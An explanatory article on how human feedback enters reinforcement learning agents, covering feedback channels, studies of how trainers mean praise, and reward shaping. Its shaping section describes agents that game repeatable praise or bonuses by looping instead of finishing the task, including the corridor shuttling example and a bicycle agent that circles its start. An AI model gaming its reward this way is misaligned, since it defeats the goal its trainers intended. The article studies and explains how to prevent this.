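# How human feedback is integrated into reinforcement learning agents

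## What is interactive reinforcement learning, and where can human feedback enter it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions, receives a number that scores each outcome, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score highest. Interactive reinforcement learning adds a person, the trainer, who watches the agent while it learns and gives it feedback. The feedback can be a click on "good" or "bad", a score, a suggested move, or direct control of the agent's actions. The system's designer has to decide which part of the learning algorithm the feedback may change. That part is the feedback's channel, and the same click can have quite different effects depending on the channel.

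People shape every reinforcement learning system to some degree. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) calls the whole field a human-in-the-loop paradigm, because specialists define the task and write the reward, domain experts decide when an agent is ready, and users choose where to use it. In interactive reinforcement learning, people also give the agent feedback while it is still learning. The best-known related method is the one used to train ChatGPT, in which a reward model learned from human judgments supplies the reward.

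### The agent without a trainer

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task formally as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the environment can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

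A corridor of four cells in a row, numbered 1 to 4, is enough to show all of these. The agent's state is the cell it stands in, and its two actions are Left and Right. Moving Left in cell 1 hits the wall and leaves the agent in place. Reaching cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, meaning one run of the task. Every other move gives 0. These numbers are the environment reward, which the task itself returns after each action, as opposed to anything a person supplies.

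The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over the whole episode, with later rewards counting for less. If the rewards from now on are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, it tries to maximise r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives the agent a mild reason to hurry. With γ at 0, the agent is myopic and considers only the next reward. We can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the episode ends at the next step. In the corridor example γ is 0.9, which on that reading means a one-in-ten chance of ending at each move.

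A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, written as a probability for each action in each state. To compare policies, the agent needs two kinds of forecast. The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted total reward the agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the discounted total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Q(s, a) therefore equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state.

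In the corridor, the best policy is to go Right every time, and we can find its values by working backwards from the end. Going Right in cell 3 finishes the episode with a reward of 1, so Q(3, Right) = 1. Going Right in cell 2 gives no reward but leads to cell 3, so Q(2, Right) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Similarly, Q(1, Right) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Going Left wastes time because the agent then has to come back. From cell 2 it leads to cell 1, whose value is 0.81, so Q(2, Left) = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. From cell 3 it leads to cell 2, so Q(3, Left) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

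| Cell | Q(Left) | Q(Right) | V under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |

The difference Q − V is called the advantage, and it measures how much better an action is than what the agent's current policy does on average. It therefore depends on the policy as well as the action. For an agent that always goes Right, the advantage of Right in cell 2 is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, because the policy already chooses Right. For an untrained agent that chooses by coin flip in every cell, Q(2, Right) is only about 0.66 and V(2) is about 0.52, so the advantage of Right is roughly 0.14.

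No agent starts out with the numbers in the table. It has to estimate them from experience, and the algorithm that does so most often is probably Q-learning, according to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning with task hierarchies. After each move from state s to state s′ with reward r, Q-learning adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

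The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and is 0 if the episode has ended. The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one made a step later. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference the agent corrects in each update.

Suppose all estimates start at 0, α is 0.5, and the agent walks straight from cell 1 to cell 4. Only the last move changes an estimate, raising Q(3, Right) to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. On a second straight walk, Q(2, Right) rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, and cell 1 gets its first non-zero estimate on the third. The reward's effect on the estimates spreads back one cell per episode. This hardly matters in a corridor, but in larger tasks it is a large part of why basic methods may need millions of samples, and why a few well-placed human judgments look attractive.

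The agent also has to try actions that don't currently look best, or it may never discover that one of them is. Action selection balances this exploration against exploitation, which means choosing what has worked so far. A common rule, ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest Q-value most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. Another, softmax, gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to its Q-value. In cell 2, softmax picks Right only 54 per cent of the time even when the Q-values are correct, so the agent goes the wrong way on nearly half its visits.

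Q-learning stores values and derives its behaviour from them. Policy-gradient methods store the policy itself, typically as an adjustable preference for each action in each state, and raise or lower those preferences according to the reward that follows. Actor–critic methods store both a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic), and use the critic's temporal-difference error to determine which way to adjust the policy. An agent can therefore store what it has learned in several places, and a trainer's input could in principle go into any of them.

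### The loop with a trainer in it

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes a generic architecture that most systems share. An agent acts in its environment and learns with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. A human trainer observes the agent's behaviour, evaluates it and gives feedback. Software converts the feedback into a form the algorithm can use and applies it to one element of the algorithm. The agent's behaviour then changes, and the trainer evaluates it again.

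In the corridor, the agent stands in cell 2 and moves Right. The trainer sees the move and clicks "good". The system may convert this click into the number +1, the label "correct", or one more mark in a tally for that cell and move, and each form suits a different kind of update. The system must also decide which move the click refers to, since people react with a delay. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) draws on an older five-step account of how a machine takes advice: it receives the advice, translates it into an internal representation, converts that into a usable form, integrates it with what it already knows, and judges the value of the advice. Designers usually fix the translation beforehand, and a single update rule often covers the last three steps.

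Useful feedback can become misleading if it is converted badly. Current work on physical robots relies heavily on interventions, in which the trainer briefly takes over the controls. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that if the robot's log keeps only the smooth stretch after the takeover, a model trained on it may attribute the person's actions to the robot's policy, so the log has to show who was acting.

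In some systems, the trainer's judgments are the only reward. More commonly, the agent learns from both the trainer and the environment. *CueLearner* (2025) notes that this reduces the amount of human data the agent needs.

### Cobot and Sophie

In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe one of the first agents to run this loop, which learned only from human judgments. Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where people chat and act out gestures by typing verbs. Every few minutes it picked one of nine actions, such as keeping quiet, raising a topic, introducing two users to each other or starting a "roll call", a word game in which others join in to agree with a slogan. Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. A hug counted as weaker praise and a spanking as weaker punishment. The program credited each response to Cobot's latest action, and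 the standard algorithm then passed it back to earlier states and actions, as it would with environment reward.

Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and 254 users gave feedback on 3,171 occasions, or about once for every twenty actions. Of these users, 218 gave feedback twenty times or fewer, while one, User M, gave it 594 times. Isbell and colleagues had expected such uneven feedback and kept a separate value function for each user, so that Cobot acted on a mixture of the preferences of whoever was in the room. The training worked for users who gave a lot of feedback and had clear preferences. For User M, Cobot learned to choose roll calls with probability 0.99, compared with 0.11 for a random pick. For most users, the learned policy stayed close to random.

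Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, which would ordinarily indicate failure. Isbell and colleagues attributed the fall partly to changing tastes and partly to contentment, since users whose preferences Cobot had learned had little reason to keep praising it. User M gave less and less feedback while getting more and more roll calls. An environment rewards the thousandth success just as it did the first, but a person usually does not, so any method that treats human feedback and environmental reward as interchangeable has to handle this difference.

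The name "interactive reinforcement learning" came a little later, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi credit its formal introduction to Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal's *Real-time Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Robots*, which presented the approach as a way for people to train assistive robots through natural interaction. In Thomaz and Breazeal's *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2005), 18 people taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. They could not give Sophie instructions and could only drag a mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1. Sophie learned from these rewards using plain Q-learning.

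Many trainers tried to use reward to show Sophie what to do next, so the two researchers changed the algorithm to accept guidance as a separate input. A normal Q-learning step selects an action, takes it, senses the reward and updates. The new version first checks whether the trainer has marked an object as guidance and, if so, chooses only among actions that involve that object. It still uses the reward in the update afterwards. Trainers could now influence the agent's next action through guidance, as well as what it learned through reward.

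Thomaz and Breazeal also noticed that under standard Q-learning, a trainer cannot see how a reward has changed the agent's choices until the agent returns to the same state, which may take a very long time. People who see no effect tend to give up, which Cobot's developers also worried about. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) still finds far more research on how agents learn from people than on how people can tell whether their feedback improved the agent.

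### Four channels, and a test for telling them apart

Najar and Chetouani identify four stages of a reinforcement learning algorithm where human feedback can enter: the reward function, the value function, the policy and the decision. The agent uses rewards to learn values, derives its policy from those values, and uses the policy to make a decision. Policy-gradient methods skip the value function. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi identify the same four stages but call the last one the exploration process, and the two surveys classify some individual methods differently.

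The names are easy to confuse because a trainer's click tends to change the agent's behaviour wherever the feedback enters. Checking which stored quantity remains changed after the trainer leaves is a more reliable way to tell them apart.

If feedback changes the reward function, it changes the agent's goal. The agent will take extra steps to collect a reward, and every value estimate that looks ahead to that reward will shift. If feedback changes a value estimate, it changes only a forecast. The goal stays the same, and experience will move a wrong forecast towards the true value as long as the agent keeps trying the action and the environment keeps giving the reward. If feedback changes the policy, the agent behaves differently but its rewards and value estimates stay the same. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses feedback this way because it then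 affects behaviour immediately. Feedback can also guide action selection without changing any stored quantity. Najar and Chetouani call this the simplest way to use advice. It steers what the agent tries without modifying its internal variables, so the agent learns only from what happens when it follows the advice.

The test needs care in two situations. One is when a system adds praise to the reward for a single step and keeps no record of it. Once the trainer leaves, the reward function is back to normal, and the praise's only remaining effect is on the value estimates, where it fades with further experience. This feedback still belongs to the reward channel, because the learning update used the praise as if it were reward from the environment.

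Many systems instead fit a function, called the human feedback model or H, to all the feedback so far, and use it to predict how the trainer would judge any action in any state. H is designed to remain after the trainer leaves, so the classification depends on where the algorithm uses H, not on whether H exists. Feedback enters through the reward channel if the algorithm adds H to the environment reward, and through the value channel if it adds H to the Q-values and saves the result. An agent may also use H only when choosing an action, without changing its Q-values, which is one of the cases on which classifications differ.

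A few methods use human input elsewhere. In some, people program the features the agent uses to recognize similar states. In one set of user experiments, this sped up learning in simulated soccer but slowed it in Super Mario. An expert can also split a task into a hierarchy of smaller tasks that the agent may reuse as skills.

The corridor example compares the four main channels for human feedback. The trainer praises one move, Right in cell 2, and the designer decides where that praise enters the learning process.

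| Channel | What the praise changes | What is left when the trainer leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The payment for Right in cell 2, until now 0 | A different reward function, and value estimates that adapt to it |
| Value estimates | The number stored as Q(2, Right) | A different forecast, which experience can correct |
| Policy | The probability of Right in cell 2 | A different habit, with rewards and forecasts as before |
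| Action selection | Which move the agent tries in cell 2 while the advice is in force | Only what the agent learned from the moves it made |

Praise arrives after the move, so a system that uses it in action selection has to store it until the agent is next in cell 2. The trainer in this example is right to praise the move, which is worth 0.9, while the alternative is worth 0.729. If the agent then behaves badly, the cause is how the algorithm used the praise.

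## What does a person mean by a piece of feedback?

The same "good" can go into any of the four channels, and so can an instruction. Najar and Chetouani list systems that feed instructions into each channel, including one that gives the agent extra reward for the action the trainer proposed. To choose a channel sensibly, a designer needs to know what trainers mean by their feedback, which often differs from the meaning built into the algorithm.

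### Kinds of feedback, from least to most specific

The table orders the main kinds of feedback by how much the agent can learn from one instance about the right action.

| Kind | Example | What the agent can conclude about the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The trainer watches two runs and prefers the one that reached cell 4 sooner | One run was better, though both may be poor, and the agent must work out which moves made the difference |
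| Evaluative feedback | "Good" after Right in cell 2 | Whether that move was a good one; after "bad", any other move could be right |
| Guidance | The trainer points at an object or a goal, such as cell 4 | The right action is among the few that involve it |
| Action advice | "Go Right", before the agent moves | The right action in the present state |
| Correction | "You should have gone Right", after a move Left | The right action in the previous state, and that the agent's own choice was wrong |
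| Demonstration | The trainer steers the agent from cell 1 to cell 4 | The right action in every state along the way |

These differences are larger in tasks with more actions. The corridor has only two moves, so "bad" after Left amounts to "go Right". Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal report in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* that the simulated kitchen where Sophie learned to bake has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions in each. There, one "bad" can leave six possible actions, while one piece of advice leaves a single action. More specific feedback also requires more of the trainer, who must know the right action and be able to express or perform it. To compare two results, the trainer only has to recognise the better one.

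Researchers don't use these names consistently. Najar and Chetouani count comparisons as evaluative feedback. They found papers that use "advice" for evaluative feedback, for instructions and even for demonstrations. Najar and Chetouani keep demonstrations separate, because a demonstrator has to carry out the task.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and replaces the single list of kinds of feedback with nine dimensions. One dimension is intent. A person may want to evaluate the agent, instruct it or describe something about the task, or may have no intention at all, like someone who grimaces while watching a robot clean. Feedback can also be absolute or relative, and its target can be something the person saw or imagined. Clicking "good" is an absolute evaluation of observed behaviour, while "You should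 walk around the carpet" is an instruction about something that hasn't happened. The scheme also separates volunteered feedback from feedback a system requests. A volunteered thumbs-up probably reflects a stronger opinion than a requested one, so an algorithm should weigh the two differently.

Feedback of any kind usually reaches the learning algorithm as a number attached to some stretch of behaviour. Metz and colleagues define processed feedback this way, and in their scheme an instruction becomes a high score for the recommended action. This format does not specify what the number measures.

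### Four readings of "good"

Suppose the system records the trainer's click in cell 2 as +1. Under the *reward* interpretation, the +1 counts toward a total that the agent should maximize over the episode. A trainer who thinks this way is designing incentives, so we would expect them to give the same reward for the same move however skilled the agent becomes, and to take care that the agent can't collect more reward by wandering than by finishing.

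On the *value* reading, the click estimates everything that will follow from the move, so the agent should not add later clicks to it. A perfectly informed trainer would score Right in cell 2 at 0.9 and Left at 0.729, both positive. These scores never change if they assume that the agent will act well from then on. If they instead assume that it will keep acting as it does now, they rise as it improves. Right in cell 2 would then score 0.66 for the coin-flipping agent and 0.9 for the trained one.

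On the *label* reading, "good" means the move matches the behaviour the trainer has in mind, and "bad" means it doesn't. The label doesn't measure how good or bad the move is. A correct move stays correct however often the agent repeats it, so the trainer should keep labelling it "good".

The *advantage* reading takes "good" to mean "better than what you usually do". *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) proposed this reading and built a learning algorithm, COACH, around it. If people give feedback this way, their praise will fade as the agent learns. Suppose the agent already goes Right in cells 1 and 3. The advantage of going Right in cell 2 is 0.14 when the agent does so half the time, 0.02 when it does so nine times in ten, and 0 when it always does.

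The advantage reading also predicts that some actions will earn praise early in training and punishment later. In a state with three actions that lead to futures worth 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the middle action has an advantage of about +0.2 for an agent that nearly always takes the worst one. Once the agent has learned to take the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −0.2. MacGlashan and colleagues consider this a useful way to teach because it always gives the learner a direction in which to improve, even when a perfect action is too unlikely for the trainer to wait for.

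### The same step after different histories

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether feedback depends on the learner's current policy by showing people identical behaviour after different histories. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. "Bad" dogs walked straight through the green squares, "alright" dogs avoided them but took a detour, and "good" dogs took the shortest permitted route. Participants knew from the start which kind of dog they had. After every step, they gave feedback using a slider with marks for treats, praise, scolding and a mild electric shock. The researchers scored the slider positions from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing.

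The dogs' behaviour was in fact fixed in advance. In the first two episodes each dog behaved according to its type, and in the third every dog took the "alright" route. The researchers then compared the feedback on the first step of the third episode, where every dog made the same move from the same square.

| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean feedback on the test step | Median |
|---|---|---|
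| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

On average, people rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it when it was not. This is hard to explain if feedback gives each action a fixed score or label. Letting the value estimate depend on the agent's policy doesn't help either, because a good dog will act well after a detour, so the detour should be worth at least as much to it as to a bad dog.

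The advantage reading predicts the correct sign of the feedback after bad and good behaviour, but it fits the "alright" group poorly. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, yet these dogs received the lowest mean score. The difference between the "alright" and "good" groups was not statistically significant, so their order may be due to chance, but the punishment of the "alright" dogs was clearly different from zero. Perhaps people expected their training to have had some effect by the third episode and judged the dog against that expectation. Individual responses varied widely, with a standard deviation above 20 points in every group, and some people punished the step even after bad behaviour.

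### Praise as a signal

In the dog experiment, people's feedback depended on the learner's history, but the results didn't show whether they meant it as an incentive. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, found a way to tell incentives from signals. Suppose an owner wants a dog to follow a path into the house and gives it a biscuit for every step towards the door. A dog that takes each biscuit as a sign of a correct step will go inside, but one that only wants biscuits will walk back and forth along the path forever. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle, meaning that the learner returns to where it started with a net gain. People who mean their feedback as an incentive should avoid creating such a cycle.

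In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 separate moves on a small grid, each made by a different virtual dog. The researchers also asked them which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would find worthwhile, to avoid guessing how much praise makes up for a scolding. Based on those answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would gain from repeating. The wording of the scale made little difference in a follow-up, where 36 of 40 people did the same when the options were physical, from a shock to a biscuit, and 35 of 40 did when they were purely verbal.

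Ho and colleagues then let people train working algorithms, in three experiments with 180 participants each. Some algorithms treated the feedback as reward to maximise, and others treated it as evidence about which policy the trainer had in mind. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but were far more successful at getting the second kind to complete the task. The reward-maximisers tended to collect praise on the path without going into the house. Their trainers kept praising them at much the same rate, even though the trainers believed that a bonus depended on the dog's final performance. The reward-maximisers were able to learn the task, since all of them did so when simulated trainers rewarded only arrival at the house and punished steps backwards or into the garden.

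This is strong evidence against the reward reading, at least for people without special training. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* similarly reports that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

Interpreting feedback as a label on the action works better, but only some people gave feedback that way. In the first experiment, 15 people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even when the dog was walking away from the house. They seem to have been marking places as permitted, so a learner that treated their praise as a label on the action would learn to go the wrong way.

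In another experiment, 41 people trained a dog that improved on a fixed schedule and then performed perfectly for seven days. Their praise for the intermediate steps declined steadily, which the label reading doesn't predict. But it still averaged about 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1 at the end, when a trainer who followed the advantage exactly would have stopped praising the dog.

### Rewards for things the agent has not yet done

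In all four readings, "good" refers to something the agent has already done, but Sophie's trainers also used reward to steer her next move. One feature of the game shows how common this was. Trainers could attach a reward to a particular object by clicking on it, and their instructions described these rewards as feedback. The learning algorithm ignored the object and treated every reward alike, so the feature only recorded what people meant.

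Thomaz and colleagues examined the rewards trainers gave when Sophie faced a shelf holding an empty bowl and an empty tray. No step of the recipe would earn praise for an empty bowl on a shelf, so a reward for it could only mean "use this next". Of the 18 trainers, 15 gave such rewards. For eight trainers, fewer than half of their object rewards were about the last object Sophie had used. In interviews, many trainers said they had tried to point Sophie towards the next object, and some added that it "didn't seem to work". An algorithm that credits these rewards to the previous action will reinforce whatever Sophie had just done.

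The trainers also favoured praise. On average, 69.8 per cent of their rewards were positive, and most trainers showed this bias in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. On the label reading, an agent that is mostly wrong should get mostly negative feedback. The advantage reading doesn't explain the bias either. The average advantage, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, is always zero, so praise and blame should balance in total size. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage Sophie, or that they gave up on punishment because Sophie showed no reaction to it. The people who judged isolated moves for Ho and colleagues did not share this bias. Their average score was −0.03, which suggests that the bias may come from working with one learner over time.

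Sophie's trainers gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of the session. Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to fall, as it had with Cobot. In interviews, trainers said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. How often people give feedback therefore depends on both the agent's performance and whether they think their feedback works, so an algorithm that treats a falling rate as a sign of success could easily be wrong.

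### Feedback as a choice among options

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) interpret all these kinds of feedback the same way, by asking what else the person could have done. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so pressing the switch is evidence that stopping was better than whatever the robot was about to do.

Their method needs two ingredients. The first is the set of options C from which the person chose. The second is a *grounding function* ψ, which turns each option into a path the robot could follow, because a reward function can score a path but not a word or a button. Pressing the off switch corresponds to the path so far followed by standing still, and leaving the switch alone corresponds to the path the robot had planned. In a comparison, the options are the two paths on display. In a demonstration, they are all the paths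 the person could have shown. If r(ψ(c)) is the reward of the path for option c, the probability that the person chooses c is

P(c) = exp[β r(ψ(c))] / Σ exp[β r(ψ(c′))]

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain.

Jeon and colleagues model praise and punishment using the finding that people judge a robot relative to their expectations. "Good" stands for the path the robot took, and "bad" for the path the trainer expected. Suppose the agent goes Right from cell 2 and straight on to cell 4, which is worth 0.9, while the trainer expected it to go Left first, which is worth 0.729. With β at 10, the probability of "good" is 1 / (1 + exp[−10 × 0.171]), or about 85 per cent. If the trainer had expected Right, the two paths would be the same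 and the probability would be 50 per cent, so the click would carry no information. This resembles the advantage reading, except that it compares behaviour with what the trainer expected, which may differ from what the agent usually does. It could therefore accommodate the punishment of the "alright" dogs, if their trainers were expecting progress.

The agent can then infer the reward from the person's choice of feedback. Suppose it starts out thinking that the trainer is equally likely to want it to go Right or, with the two payoffs swapped, Left. A single "good" after Right, from a trainer who expected Left, raises its confidence in Right from 50 to 85 per cent. Further feedback of any kind can update the same belief, because each choice has a probability under each candidate reward. The agent can also learn from which kind of feedback the person chooses. If a person switches the robot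 off when they could have nudged it onto a better path, stopping was probably the better remedy.

When every kind of feedback is expressed in the same form, researchers can compare how much each reveals about the reward, rather than about the next action. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, assuming a teacher who never makes mistakes. With a limit of five queries, demonstrations ruled out the most candidate reward functions, because each one shows that a path is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, because a teacher can compare any two paths, including two bad ones, while a demonstration doesn't show how bad paths rank against each other. Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations, where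 demonstrations were the best feedback to request early on and comparisons were better for later refinement.

The answer also depends on where the feedback is given. In a grid world with lava, Larian and colleagues found that randomly placed emergency stops gave more information about the reward than randomly chosen comparisons. The stops clustered at the edge of the lava, where they gave information about the most important part of the reward, while most random pairs of paths differed little in how much they touched the lava.

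All these inferences depend on the designer's guess about the options the person had in mind. When Sophie's trainers rewarded the empty bowl, they were choosing among objects for Sophie to use next. A system built on the assumption that they were choosing between praise and punishment for her last move will draw the wrong conclusion, and the larger its β, the higher the probability it will assign to that conclusion. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a mistaken model of the person can learn a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

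## What happens when feedback is added to the reward?

The most direct way to use a trainer's "good" is to pay the agent for it. The system converts the feedback into a number F and adds it to the environment reward R, so that the agent learns from

R′ = R + F

while the rest of the algorithm stays as it was. This is reward shaping, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi consider the plain sum to be its most common form. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, trace the name to experimental psychology. B. F. Skinner taught rats to push a lever by rewarding any movement towards it, since a rat rewarded only for the push itself might take a very long time to produce one.

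### How praise reaches earlier moves

Suppose the trainer gives the corridor agent +1 whenever it goes Right in cell 2. Q-learning handles this praise like any other reward. With all estimates at 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, the first straight walk to the goal raises Q(2, Right) to 0.5, while the environment reward alone would leave it at 0. On the second walk, the update for cell 1 uses the estimate for cell 2, so Q(1, Right) rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Without the praise, Q(1, Right) stays at 0 until the third walk and then reaches only 0.10. The trainer never judged the move in cell 1, but the agent now favors it because it leads to praise.

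Feedback helps most when the environment reward is sparse. In a corridor of 100 cells, an agent that wanders at random from cell 1 takes 9,900 moves on average to first reach the goal, and until then all its estimates stay at 0. It takes only 2,550 moves on average to receive praise for going Right in cell 50. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi add that extra reward is also useful in highly random environments, and that people can use it to fit an agent's behaviour to their wishes as well as to speed up learning.

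The same updates also spread mistakes. If the trainer clicks a moment late and the system credits the wrong move, every move that leads to it gains value too.

### Why the corridor agent stops finishing

Trouble starts when the agent can earn the same praise again. Suppose the +1 arrives every time the agent goes Right in cell 2, either because the trainer keeps clicking or because a stored human feedback model supplies the number. The agent can then go Right from cell 2, come back Left from cell 3, and repeat. It collects 1 on every second move, which from cell 2 is worth

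1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26

Going straight to the goal earns the praise once and then the environment reward, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. In cell 3, Left is worth 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74 and Right is worth 1, so an agent that maximises R′ will never choose to finish.

Praise smaller than the goal's reward can still make the agent turn back. If each click is worth p, turning back in cell 3 earns a higher return whenever p is above (1 − γ²)/γ, which is about 0.21 when γ is 0.9. The threshold falls sharply as the agent looks further ahead, from 1.5 when γ is 0.5 to 0.02 when γ is 0.99. This is one reason researchers have experimented with discounting human reward more steeply.

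The failure can also appear late, after training seems to have worked. With the updates above, three straight walks to the goal bring Q(2, Right) to 1.325. A step Left from cell 3 then leads to a cell with a discounted value of 0.9 × 1.325 = 1.19, which is more than the reward at the goal, and two exploratory steps Left can be enough to make Left the preferred move. Harutyunyan and colleagues saw this kind of decline in a 20 by 20 grid, where the agent had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right. Besides the reward at the goal, it received +1 for every move right or down. Its performance got worse over 100 episodes as it learned to collect the bonus by going round in circles.

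A trainer could break the loop by punishing the step back. If every Left in cell 3 gets −1, each round trip earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and shuttling forever is worth only 0.53. But the people in Ho and colleagues' experiments kept praising reward-maximising dogs that never went into the house, and Sophie's trainers gave far more praise than punishment.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) met the problem when training an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their agent earned a bonus whenever it rode closer to the goal and lost nothing when it rode the other way. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent kept circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen reduces the case to a short track where every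 move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each move towards it adds a bonus of 3. One move forward and one back then give a total of 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, the agent can repeat this until its total exceeds any reward for reaching the goal.

A loop does less damage when the task is to keep going. In the cart-pole task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to stop a pole on top from falling. Harutyunyan and colleagues added a bonus for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. With each version using its best discount factor, agents with the bonus kept the pole up for an average of 9,511 of a possible 10,000 steps in the last tenth of training, compared with 5,115 for agents without it. The bonus still changed the goal, because an agent that held the pole perfectly upright would do the original task perfectly but earn no bonus, so it would score lower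 than an agent that let the pole sway.

### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that removes these loops. The designer first gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any rough measure of how promising the state is. Each move from s to s′ then earns

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

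*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), a robotics comparison, explains that direct shaping rewards an agent for the current level of Φ, while potential-based shaping rewards it for increasing Φ. Under potential-based shaping, an agent gains reward when it moves to a better state and loses that gain if it goes back.

The proof takes a few lines. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards add up to

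[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later term except the last. If the path ends in state s_T after T moves, what remains is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first part disappears if the final state has a potential of 0. It also disappears if the path never ends and Φ is bounded, because γᵀ shrinks towards 0. The extra rewards therefore add up to −Φ(s₀) whichever route the agent takes. For any policy, the new and old values are related by

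Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The added feedback therefore leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property called policy invariance. Klassen notes that a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal, because the equation holds for every policy.

We can check this in the corridor by setting Φ(1) = 0, Φ(2) = 0.5, Φ(3) = 1 and Φ(4) = 0. Going Right in cell 2 earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4, and coming back earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.55. One round trip now earns 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.55 = −0.095, and repeating it forever gives a discounted return of −0.5, which equals −Φ(2).

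| Reward the agent maximises | Straight from cell 2 to the goal | Shuttling between cells 2 and 3 forever |
|---|---|---|
| Environment reward only | 0.9 | 0 |
| With +1 for every Right in cell 2 | 1.9 | 5.26 |
| With the potential-based reward | 0.4 | −0.5 |

The potential lowers both options by 0.5 and leaves the gap between them at 0.9. The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. If Φ(4) were −2, the last move would lose an extra 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 in reward. That is more than the agent gets for reaching the goal, so it would again do better to shuttle.

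Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any additive reward without this form may make a suboptimal policy look best if the designer knows nothing more about the task. Praise of 0.1 for every Right in cell 2 is not potential-based, but it does no harm in this corridor because it is below the threshold of 0.21. A trainer would have to know the corridor's layout and rewards to be sure of that. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) extends the theorem by working out all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

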